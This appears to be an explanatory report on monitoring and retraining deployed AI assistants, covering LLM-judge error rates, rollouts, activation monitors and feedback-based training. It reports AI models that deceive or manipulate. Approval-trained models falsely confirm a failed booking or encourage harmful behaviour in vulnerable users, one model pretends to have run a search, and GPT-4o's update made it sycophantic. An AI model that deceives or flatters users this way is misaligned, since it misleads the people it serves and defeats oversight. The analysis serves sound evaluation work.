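| LLM judges | Faults visible in a transcript, at any volume | Facts outside the transcript, and often faults that span several messages |
| Human review | Subtle faults and new kinds of fault | Most conversations, because reading is slow |

Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a passenger that her cancelled flight doesn't qualify for a refund. She thanks it, gives it five stars and has no reason to complain or come back. Every tool worked, and her account shows no wrong payment because none was made. The conversation also improves the airline's self-service rate, the share of customers who manage without a human. A judge or reviewer will notice the error only by checking the answer against her ticket and the current rules.

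The airline could find her by starting from its own records instead of the conversations. It could list everyone whose flight it cancelled, remove those who got a refund or a new seat, and check which of the rest had asked the assistant. This works when the operator can calculate what each customer was owed. A health assistant's operator usually can't do this, because a user who wrongly stayed at home may later go to a hospital that doesn't share data with the operator.

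### Estimating the failure rate from a judge's flags

An LLM judge can read every conversation, but an operator can't treat the share it flags as the share that is bad. Suppose an assistant has one million conversations a month, of which 2% are bad. The judge flags 90% of the bad conversations (its sensitivity) and clears 97% of the good ones (its specificity).

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
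| Flagged | 18,000 | 29,400 | 47,400 |
| Cleared | 2,000 | 950,600 | 952,600 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 38% of the flagged conversations are bad, because good conversations outnumber bad ones 49 to 1 and even a small error rate on the good ones produces many false alarms. The flags still help reviewers find cases to put right, since a flagged conversation is 19 times as likely to be bad as one chosen at random. But reading all 47,400 at three minutes each would take about 15 full-time staff, who would still miss the 2,000 bad conversations the judge did not flag.

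The operator can recover the 2% from the flagged rate if it knows the judge's error rates. The flagged rate is the sum of correct flags and false alarms, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard solution, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

```
true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
          = (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1)
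          = 0.0174 / 0.87
          = 0.02
```

The result is very sensitive to the assumed specificity. If the true failure rate is 2% and the operator assumes the judge clears 97% of good conversations, the formula gives 0.9% when the judge actually clears 98% and 3.1% when it clears 96%. Even labels for 1,000 good conversations would only estimate the specificity to within about one percentage point, so the operator would know little more than that the failure rate is between 0.8% and 3.2%.

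Rarer failures are harder to count. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a model to search police crash reports for pregnancies, warns that when about one case in a thousand is positive, false alarms outnumber true cases and make the corrected count meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect. At that rate, about 3% of the airline judge's flags would be correct. A weak judge also makes the corrected estimate unreliable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, because the correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. If sensitivity and specificity add up to only 1.1, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the estimate by ten points.

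The operator should also measure the judge's errors on labelled conversations drawn from live traffic, with a known chance of selection for each. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that error rates measured on a convenient set of examples can mislead if the judge makes more errors on some kinds of content than on others. For example, a judge that does well on short questions about baggage may do badly on long disputes about refunds.

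For a failure rate of a few percent, it may be simplest to have people read a random sample. If reviewers read 1,000 conversations and 2% are bad, the margin of error is about 0.9 points, slightly smaller than that of the corrected estimate above. The operator can then use the judge to refine this estimate. Suppose reviewers find that 1.7% of a random sample are bad, and the judge flags 4.4% of the sample but 4.74% of all conversations. The sample was probably a little better than average, so the operator should adjust the 1.7% upwards, to about 1.8%. With a judge this accurate, the adjustment improves precision about as much as reviewing 50% more conversations would.

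### Rare failures and small declines

Suppose reviewers read 30,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no dangerous advice. The true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 10,000, by the 3/n rule for trials without a failure. With a million conversations a month, up to about 100 users could get dangerous advice each month.

This assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice 60%, the bound is only 1 in 6,000. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two people independently read the same 80 transcripts. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine. In seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect.

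Small declines also take many cases to detect. To compare an old version that succeeds 90% of the time with a new one that succeeds 87% of the time, an operator needs:

```
cases per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13] / (0.90 − 0.87)²
                  ≈ 1,770
```

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real decline of this size. The sample size assumes correct labels. Using the judge's flags instead of human labels raises it to about 2,600, because the judge's false flags add noise and its missed failures shrink the measured difference. Detecting that a rare failure has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 correctly labelled cases per version.

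Given these numbers, an operator can't rely on a few dozen trial conversations after each change. The numbers also hold only if the cases are independent. A hundred conversations about the same storm, all with the same wrong rule, provide much less information than a hundred unrelated ones.

### What LLM judges overlook

Zhang and colleagues compared the automatic checks on the coffee brand's assistant with reviews by people who read whole transcripts and the tool calls. In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automatic checks had caught two of them. In another batch of 100 conversations, the checks reported no failures, but the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

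The checks did best with faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. They mostly missed faults that depend on earlier messages. In one scenario, a customer with dairy items in her cart says she has just realised she is allergic to dairy, then tells the assistant to confirm the order anyway. To tell whether the assistant handled this safely, someone has to compare the allergy with the cart. An airline's judge would face the same difficulty if a passenger mentioned a wedding in her second message and got a flight recommendation in her ninth.

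The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned the cart or the confirmation of an order. But its scoring form had headings only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice, and the gate ignored all of them.

Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the missing categories, showing the judge how the cart changed between messages, and letting serious findings fail a conversation. These ideas are sensible but untested. If every note had counted as a failure, the gate would have failed 57% of the conversations. The two people who labelled transcripts found defects in 11% and 19% of their sample, so many of the judge's notes may have been false alarms. The study didn't measure specificity. Its conversations came from a test program that favours difficult cases, so the checks would probably catch a larger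 share of the faults in ordinary traffic.

No formula can correct a flagged rate of zero. The judge flagged nothing in the batch with 23 confirmed defects, so the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a failure rate of zero or less whatever the judge's error rates. Only independent review could have revealed the problem.

### How Nubank calibrated its judges

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, tests its customer-support assistants. It gives the most detail on the assistant that answers questions about undelivered bank cards. Calibrating an AI judge here means comparing its verdicts with people's and revising its instructions until the two agree well enough.

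Three of the bank's analysts labelled each conversation and explained their reasons, and the majority decided. Each judge checked one thing, such as whether the assistant had collected a complete delivery address. That judge's first instructions were about 12 lines long, and it wrongly failed conversations in which nobody needed a new card. An optimisation program used the analysts' explanations to rewrite the instructions, which grew to about 80 lines and now start by asking whether the customer needs a replacement card at all. Accuracy on conversations set aside for testing was as follows:

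| Judge | Always giving the commoner answer | First instructions | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card reissue failures | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Address collection | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Check of delivery data | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

Without the human labels, nobody would have known that the first address judge was worse than no judge. The 88.9% accuracy is uncertain because the researchers kept only 30% of the 90 conversations for testing. The judge was right on 24 of those 27, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 72% to 96%. The paper reports a confidence interval of ±0.00, but that only means repeated runs gave the same answers.

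Accuracy on a balanced test set is also a poor guide to how many flags will be correct in live traffic. In the delivery-data judge's test set, about 43% of conversations belonged to the rarer class. If that judge were right 73% of the time on good and bad conversations alike, and 2% of live conversations were bad, only about 5% of its flags would be correct. The judge could still help compare two versions of an assistant, since both would have the same false alarms, but it would be a poor way to find harmed customers.

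Gupta and colleagues also measured how well seven models agreed when they used the same instructions. They used Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Zhang and colleagues' two human reviewers agreed on 90% of transcripts, but because defects were rare they would have agreed on 74% by chance, so their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. At Nubank, rewriting the instructions for the reissue judge raised the kappa between GPT-4.1 and its smaller version from 0 to 0.745, and GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.950. This shows that the instructions had become clearer, but not that the verdicts were right, because seven models can follow the same mistaken instruction.

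### Five deployments and the link to test scores

Nubank released new versions of five assistants and compared them online with earlier versions. Customers rated each conversation using a Net Promoter Score, the share of enthusiastic customers minus the share of unhappy ones.

| Assistant | Satisfaction compared with human experts | Change in satisfaction score | Change in self-service rate |
|---|---|---|---|
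| Debt management | 23.6 lower | up 40 | up 2.9 |
| Card management | 1.1 lower | up 38.3 | up 4.8 |
| Card delivery | 10 lower | up 37 | up 29 |
| Product explainer | 6.2 lower | up 12.3 | down 1.5 |
| Credit limit | 7.1 lower | up 4.5 | up 7.5 |

All figures are in points. The gains are large, but the card-delivery assistant started from a very low base. Its baseline version could only search help pages and transfer customers to a human, while later versions could track a delivery and order a new card. Satisfaction and self-service also don't measure whether the answers were right. The paper notes that an operator can raise an assistant's satisfaction score by handing its hardest cases to people.

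Gupta and colleagues mainly claim that offline scores reliably predict live results, so teams need fewer online comparisons. They base this on successive versions of the card-delivery assistant. The two versions that improved most offline, with judged failures falling by about 20 to 25 points, also had the largest gains in satisfaction. Another version showed little improvement either offline or live.

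This is encouraging, and better than most operators can offer, but the claim is too strong for the evidence. The paper covers only about ten versions and gives no correlation coefficient. The researchers discarded versions with poor offline scores before release, so nobody knows how those would have done with customers. Many of the versions also gained new tools. Being able to order a replacement card, for example, would improve both the judges' scores and customers' moods, so a few such additions could account for most of the correlation. The offline scores might then be a poor guide to whether a small change in wording helps.

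The other assistants don't show a simple relationship between judged failures and satisfaction either. For debt management, satisfaction rose by 40 points while judged failures fell by only 3.5. For credit limits, two kinds of judged failure fell by 15 and 11 points, yet satisfaction rose by only 4.5. The judges measured different things for each product, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but an operator couldn't have predicted the size of the live gain from the offline one. Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky (2026), in *AURA*, cite a more extreme case at Netflix, where large offline improvements to recommendations produced no gain with viewers. Tests with simulated patients also failed to predict how real people would fare with health advice.

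#### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI tested the link more thoroughly, though for misbehaviour rather than satisfaction, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. A judge then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers ran the same judge on live conversations.

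Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Part of this correlation arises because some faults remain more common than others from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the live results. On their main measure, these predictions were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The method was more useful when behaviour changed, predicting the right direction 84% of the time where a rate changed by at least half.

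The least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test setup and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the advice to test the served system applies here too.

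An airline could replay its own past conversations in this way before changing models. It would have to simulate the booking system, since the new model might otherwise cancel a customer's real booking during the test. Replay can also easily miss very rare events. A serious failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

### What smaller companies do

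Nubank's methods are probably unusual. Between December 2025 and January 2026, *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies affiliated with a startup accelerator. Asked whether they were confident that each update had improved their product, 63% reported low confidence and another 7% none. About 26% had no explicit criteria for judging quality, and a third relied on people inspecting a small set of model examples. Six companies (22%) used the results of online comparisons in development. At 70% of the companies, developers did the testing as a side task. Three companies relied entirely on user feedback after release, the approach most likely to miss problems users don't notice, such as the case of the passenger who never learns about her refund.

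The sample is small. Of the 50 invited companies, 23 didn't reply, and most of those that did sell to businesses. The researchers were also developing a testing framework, so they had an interest in finding a need for one. But the companies' most common technical complaint was unstable output, cited by 59%, which fits Pan and colleagues' finding that reliability is developers' main difficulty.

*AlphaEval* is a benchmark of 94 tasks from real work at seven companies, such as screening CVs and choosing parts for an order. The best of 14 combinations of model and product, which used Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.4 out of 100. The same model scored 53.5 in another product. When an order had no possible solution, most responses gave a made-up one without mentioning that the requirements conflicted. An automatic format check would pass such an answer, and a customer might accept it too.

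### Detecting drift

Drift is a change over time that makes earlier test results less valid. Customers may start asking about something new, the airline may change its policy, a tool may return different data, or the supplier may update the model. The share of flagged conversations can rise in any of these cases, or when somebody edits the judge's instructions.

Suppose an airline's assistant fails in 8% of conversations about refunds and 1% of all others. In a normal week, 10% of conversations are about refunds, and the overall failure rate is 1.7%. After a storm, refunds make up 40% of conversations and the overall rate rises to 3.8%, though the assistant hasn't changed. The storm passengers need help, but rolling back to an older version of the assistant wouldn't provide it. The airline can tell whether the assistant has become worse or the mix of requests has changed by comparing failure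 rates within each type of request.

The daily test of fixed cases on the live product reveals changes in the model, prompt or tools. To check the judge, an operator can have it regrade a set of old transcripts with human labels at intervals. If its verdicts change, the judge has drifted. Kim and colleagues, who built a system at Disney that reads records of viewing sessions, found that judges marked 19.5% of sessions as bad on one platform and 4.1% on another. They warn against comparing the two figures because the judges had different instructions, and one set of instructions changed partway through.

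Some change from week to week is normal. In Williams and colleagues' data, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more while a single model was in service than between successive models, though updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. An operator therefore has to know the usual variation before setting an alarm. With a million conversations a month, the judge in the earlier example would check about 33,000 a day and flag 4.74% of them. Chance alone would rarely push the daily figure above 5.1%, and an alarm set at that level would detect a rise in the true failure rate from 2% to about 2.4%.

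The same alarm would miss a severe failure that affects only a small group. If 33 passengers a day ask about refunds to gift cards and the assistant starts failing all of them, the overall flagged rate rises by less than 0.1 percentage points. Kim and colleagues give the example of children's profiles in one region getting promotions for horror films while the averages look normal. Their system has models search the records for such groups, which is affordable because judging 96,801 sessions cost only $321. But an operator that monitors many groups will also get many false alarms. With 20 independent measures, each with a 5% daily false-alarm rate, it should expect one false alarm a day on average.

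### Gradual rollout and rollback

A gradual rollout gives a new version to a small, randomly chosen share of users and extends it if nothing goes wrong. Nubank starts at 1% to 5% and watches satisfaction, self-service, handoffs and errors. If a new version of the airline's assistant fails in 5% of conversations instead of 2%, releasing it to everyone causes 30,000 extra failed conversations a month, compared with 300 if only 1% of users get it.

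The disadvantage is that the airline learns slowly. One percent of a million monthly conversations is about 330 a day, so the airline needs five or six days to collect the 1,770 cases it must label to detect a fall from 90% to 87%. It needs over two months to notice that a one-in-a-thousand failure has doubled.

The operator should decide in advance what will stop the rollout. One payment to the wrong person may be enough. For an average such as the success rate, the operator should fix the number of cases first or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks. An operator who checks the average every day and stops at the first bad result will eventually reject a good version by chance.

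A rollback returns users to the previous version. It requires the whole earlier configuration, including the prompt, tool descriptions and business rules, and the supplier must still offer the old model. Nubank gives each part of the prompt its own version number, so engineers can in principle restore a single part. But a rollback doesn't recover money or seats. The airline still has to find the passengers who used the faulty version and correct their bookings, so it needs to record which version handled each conversation. A switch that turns off refunds but leaves the assistant able to answer questions also helps, because the airline can use it within minutes, before anyone knows the cause.

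### Privacy and inspection

Monitoring requires reading conversations that may mention illnesses, debts and addresses. Gupta and colleagues report that the bank Nubank removes or masks names and sensitive financial details before using conversations for tests, limits who can see them and for how long, and records each access. It also bars outside model suppliers by contract from training on the data.

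Masking personal details can also remove information that reviewers need. A reviewer can't tell whether a dose was safe if the software has deleted the patient's age, or whether a flight was suitable if it has deleted the date of the wedding the user was traveling to. Replacing an exact age with a range would preserve more useful information than deleting it, but would also reveal more about the patient.

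Some conversations are off limits to monitoring. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, which people may choose for their most sensitive questions, and conversations with attached files, such as one in which a patient uploads her blood test. If an operator can inspect 70% of its conversations, and 2% of those are bad but 6% of the rest are, the overall rate is 3.2%.

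An operator could have an automated judge read private conversations and report only totals. This protects users from curious staff, but measuring the judge's error rates on these conversations requires human labels, and the formula that corrects the totals depends on those rates. Asking a random sample of users for permission to review one particular conversation would help, although users who agree may differ from those who refuse.

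### Monitors that read the model's internal activity

The methods described so far all examine what an assistant wrote or did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

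Developers have also started to look inside the model. As a language model runs, it produces large sets of numbers called activations, and researchers can train other software to detect patterns in them or translate them into text. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team sees a more urgent need to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations. The team is concerned that people will catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only what it writes could miss more.

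A monitor that reads a model's activations might one day reveal that an assistant recommended a flight because of the airline's commission, even though its reply mentioned only the schedule. It would be less useful for catching an outdated refund rule, since the activations may look normal when a model treats a wrong document as correct. Most operators also use models through an API that doesn't expose activations, so they would depend on the developer to run the monitor and report the results.

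## Retraining on what users say and do

An operator that finds a bad conversation has to decide what to fix. Suppose the airline's assistant quoted last year's refund rules because nobody had removed them from the help pages. The operator can replace the page within minutes, check the new text before it goes live and restore the old one if necessary. Training the model to give the right answer despite the outdated page would take longer, and the model might learn to ignore the page and be wrong again when the rules next change.

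People can't check a change to a model's weights by reading it, and training a model on refunds can also change how it handles baggage. Retraining therefore makes sense mainly when the model keeps choosing badly despite having the right rules, working tools and all the facts it needs. It would not have fixed the serving bugs and harness faults at Anthropic, which occurred without any change to the weights.

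### The retraining loop

Retraining on live use is a loop, because each new model produces new conversations and new failures. Suppose the assistant told a passenger to take a later flight without asking when she had to arrive. The operator would go through these steps:

1. Collect the conversation, the tool results and the version of the rules that the model had.
2. Filter out conversations that it has no permission to use or too little evidence to judge.
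3. Attribute the fault. If the harness had dropped a message in which she mentioned the wedding, the harness needs the repair.
4. Build a correction, here a reply that asks when she needs to be in Denver.
5. Train the model on many such corrections.
6. Test the new model on other cases, including ones the old model got right.
7. Release it to a small share of users first, and start again with what they report.

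Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a good reply word for word. Preference training makes the better of two replies more likely and the worse one less likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring program called a reward model rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually uses a reward model built from people's preferences.

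Attributing faults and writing corrections is slow, so operators may be tempted to skip both steps and train directly on users' thumbs-up ratings, which take no effort to collect.

### Satisfied shoppers with the wrong product

Users normally rate advice before they have experienced its results. A reply that raises their hopes can therefore earn a better rating than an accurate one. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when a model learns from such ratings. They built a mock shop in which only the assistant could see the products' features, and scored each shopper's decision:

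```
utility = 0                                    if the shopper buys nothing
        = −1                                   if the product lacks the required feature
        = cheapest suitable price / price paid otherwise
```

A large language model simulated the shoppers and chose the better of two conversations. In one version of the training, it chose straight after the conversation. In the other, it first received information about whether the product met the requirement. Training on the immediate choices raised satisfaction, while utility fell below zero. One model trained this way told a shopper that two televisions had the 8K resolution he needed, when none of the three on offer had it.

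The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of either model:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings given with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An operator that collected only the first rating would have found no meaningful difference. The participants read prewritten replies about fictional products and had no money at stake, so the gap may be smaller in a real shop. But the mechanism doesn't depend on those details. With hindsight, the outcome comes from a simulation that doesn't use the assistant's reply, so the assistant gains nothing by sounding optimistic. An airline could skip the simulation and ask passengers for their rating after they land.

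### Training on hearts

Meta tried training its chatbot on real users' approval. Users can react to a reply with a heart ("Love"), and they do so for about one message in 1,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a reward model that predicts hearts. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, weighting hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed, and compared them online with at least a million prompts each.

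The version with the highest weight got 28% more hearts, or about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The middle version got 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. The paper's introduction describes the 28% gain as achieved "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with the 16% drop in helpfulness.

People often give a heart to a friendly farewell, and the training raised the share of replies containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8%. In some conversations the chatbot said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it gave justified refusals lower scores because users seldom like them. Scoring refusals this way would be a serious flaw for an assistant that has to tell passengers they can't have a refund.

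Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's offline scores had a correlation of 0.95 with live changes in the rate of hearts, which few offline tests achieve. This is evidence that the scores predicted hearts, but not that anyone got better advice.

### Lying about a failed booking

Stronger training on approval can produce deception, at least in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. The simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant admitted the error. The assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for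 example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

In a simulated therapy setting, only some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when these users made up 2% of all users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else sensible advice. The model's average behaviour across all users would hardly have changed. The researchers tried adding safety training and having an LLM judge filter the data. Each helped in some settings, but sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

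The vulnerable users in the experiment were easy to spot because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible. Real conversations contain fainter clues. The booking result doesn't depend on gullible users, since anyone who can't see the tool's response might reward a false confirmation. The operator can avoid rewarding this particular lie by basing the reward for a booking on data from the booking system rather than on user feedback.

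Real conversations show a similar but less dramatic pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude to find ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead them to hand over decisions about what they value. Fewer than one in 1,000 were severe cases. In separate data from users who had left feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were below average where users appeared to have already acted on distorted values or made choices they didn't endorse. This fits the shopping experiment, in which ratings dropped once people knew the outcome, though users who come back to describe a regret may not be typical.

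Experiments on sycophancy help explain the high ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who got flattering replies about a personal conflict rated them higher in quality and trusted the AI more, but were less willing to repair the conflict. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time. Those who picked it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

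### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described this problem in ChatGPT, a product with hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It could have encouraged someone who was about to quit a job or stop a treatment, when they needed to be asked about their decision.

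The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory does so broadly.

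The offline test results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In the online comparison, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such comparisons partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the training. This comparison was poorly suited to revealing the fault, because a model that has learned to win approval will probably do well when approval is what's counted.

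Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They hadn't specifically identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and favourable metrics, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was quicker, but it only weakened a tendency that training had put into the weights.

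OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the online comparison looks good. The second promise matters more, because the next fault may again be one that nobody has written a test for. The new thumbs-up reward is a plausible cause of the sycophancy, but OpenAI published no measurements of how much each change contributed, so outsiders can't tell how large its effect was. In its first statement, quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

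### How much of the flattery comes from approval

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) complicates the usual explanation that models flatter because people reward flattery. The paper measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three benchmarks, giving nine comparisons. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after the later stage of preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

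Preference data also seem to reward agreement less uniformly than people often assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. On average, people preferred somewhat more validating replies, but often where agreement was appropriate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains formally how training can magnify any bias towards agreement in the preferences. On this account, a more accurate reward model would not fix the problem, because it would reproduce the bias.

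These results don't show that the GPT-4o update was harmless. Yang and colleagues studied small models trained on published datasets, while OpenAI added a signal from live users to a deployed model, and the model's behavior changed noticeably within one release. But the findings do mean that removing thumbs-up data won't make an assistant candid. An operator that fine-tunes on its own best conversations should also check them for flattery, since the model will learn to imitate it.

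### CARE: retraining on diagnosed failures

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, retrains its customer-service model without using customers' ratings as a training signal. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which handles complaints about missing food, late deliveries and refunds on the company's Keeta platform in seven regions, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong. Meituan wanted to replace GPT-5.4, which was expensive to run, with its own 31-billion-parameter model.

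The researchers decided against using customer satisfaction as the reward because most customers never leave a rating, and those who do may be rating a late courier or cold food rather than the assistant. They first used supervised learning to fine-tune an open model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, on past conversations, most of them handled by GPT-5.4. The new model then served part of the live traffic, and the researchers used its failures to retrain it over five rounds.

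#### Inspection and attribution

An external language model continuously inspects live conversations. It receives the dialogue, tool results, order records and the rules in force, but not which model wrote the replies or how anyone scored them, so that it doesn't mark a conversation as bad because of which model wrote it. A low rating or a long dialogue can make a conversation suspicious, but doesn't prove that it failed. Suspicious cases are analysed, a separate reviewer challenges the analysis, and only confirmed failures go further. Unclear cases count as neither good nor bad.

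Two conversations from Saudi Arabia show why this care is needed. In the first, a frustrated customer asked about a refund, never got its status and saw a card for the wrong merchant's order. The inspection cleared this apparent failure because the lookup tool had returned no order number, and the procedure then allowed the assistant only to ask which order the customer meant. In the second, a customer had paid for desserts and got no confirmation, and the assistant looked up a three-day-old order from a different merchant. When the customer corrected it, the assistant acknowledged the correction but displayed the old order again, and the customer ended up with a human. The inspection confirmed this as a bad case.

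Even then, the model may not be at fault, since the lookup tool had also returned the old order. Attribution decides where each confirmed failure goes:

| Cause | What happens |
|---|---|
| The model chose wrongly with valid rules and tools | Retraining |
| The procedure or prompt is wrong or ambiguous | Someone rewrites it |
| A tool, the harness or the routing failed | Engineers repair it |
| The inspector's verdict lacks support | The team discards the label and recalibrates the inspector |
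| A timeout or missing record | Engineers restore the service and record no quality label |

Where possible, the system replays the conversation with a different model, prompt or tool to see which change removes the failure.

#### Cutting the conversation at the first wrong decision

For each failure caused by the model, the system finds the earliest decision that the rules didn't allow and excludes everything after it from the training input. The later messages reply to a mistake that a corrected model wouldn't have made, so there is no sensible way to correct them. If a tool caused the earliest fault, the case goes to repair even when the model also made mistakes later.

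Another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, then proposes the smallest change that would correct the decision, and a separate verifier checks it. The correction may use only what the assistant knew at the time. If a status tool returned "not picked up" and the assistant said the food was still being prepared, the correction can remove the unsupported claim but can't add a status that became known only later. In the airline example, the corrected reply would ask the passenger when she has to arrive. It couldn't recommend the 6:10 flight based on a wedding she hadn't mentioned yet, because that would teach the model to guess.

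#### Self-distillation with hindsight

In distillation, one model, the student, learns to match the probabilities that another, the teacher, gives to each next token. In CARE, both start as the same model. The student gets only the original input and writes a fresh reply. The teacher, a frozen copy, also gets the diagnosis, the faulty reply and the verified correction. It doesn't write a reply of its own. It goes through the student's reply and computes, at every position, how likely it would have made each possible next token. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

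```
loss at one position = max(0, sum of q(v) × [ln q(v) − ln p(v)])
```

In this formula, p is the student's probability for token v, q is the teacher's, and the sum covers the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. Suppose the first word can only be "When" or "Take". The student assigns them probabilities of 10% and 90%, while the teacher, given the hint that the mistake was failing to ask, assigns 80% and 20%. The loss is 0.8 × ln 8 + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36, and training raises the student's probability for "When". Where the hint makes no difference, the two distributions match and the loss is zero. Training therefore changes the decision that went wrong and leaves most other behaviour unchanged.

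This matters because there is so little data. The last round used only 280 corrections.

#### Release gates

A new version first runs a simulation test of 559 cases built from the current procedures. As in τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and a program keeps the order records. A case passes if the assistant took the required steps, did nothing forbidden and left the records in the right state. The inspection procedure then examines the same conversations for bad cases, including problems of language and service that the pass mark ignores. The two results form one score:

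```
score = ½ × [simulation accuracy + (100 − bad-case rate)]
```

The new version must score at least as high as the current one. It must then perform well enough in an online comparison with GPT-5.4, and a person must approve the release.

### What improved, and what the simulation missed

| Version | Simulation accuracy | Bad cases | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 93.0% | 6.42% | 4.6 points lower |
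| Round 1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | 8.0 lower |
| Round 2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | 4.9 lower |
| Round 3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | 3.1 lower |
| Round 4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | 0.3 higher |
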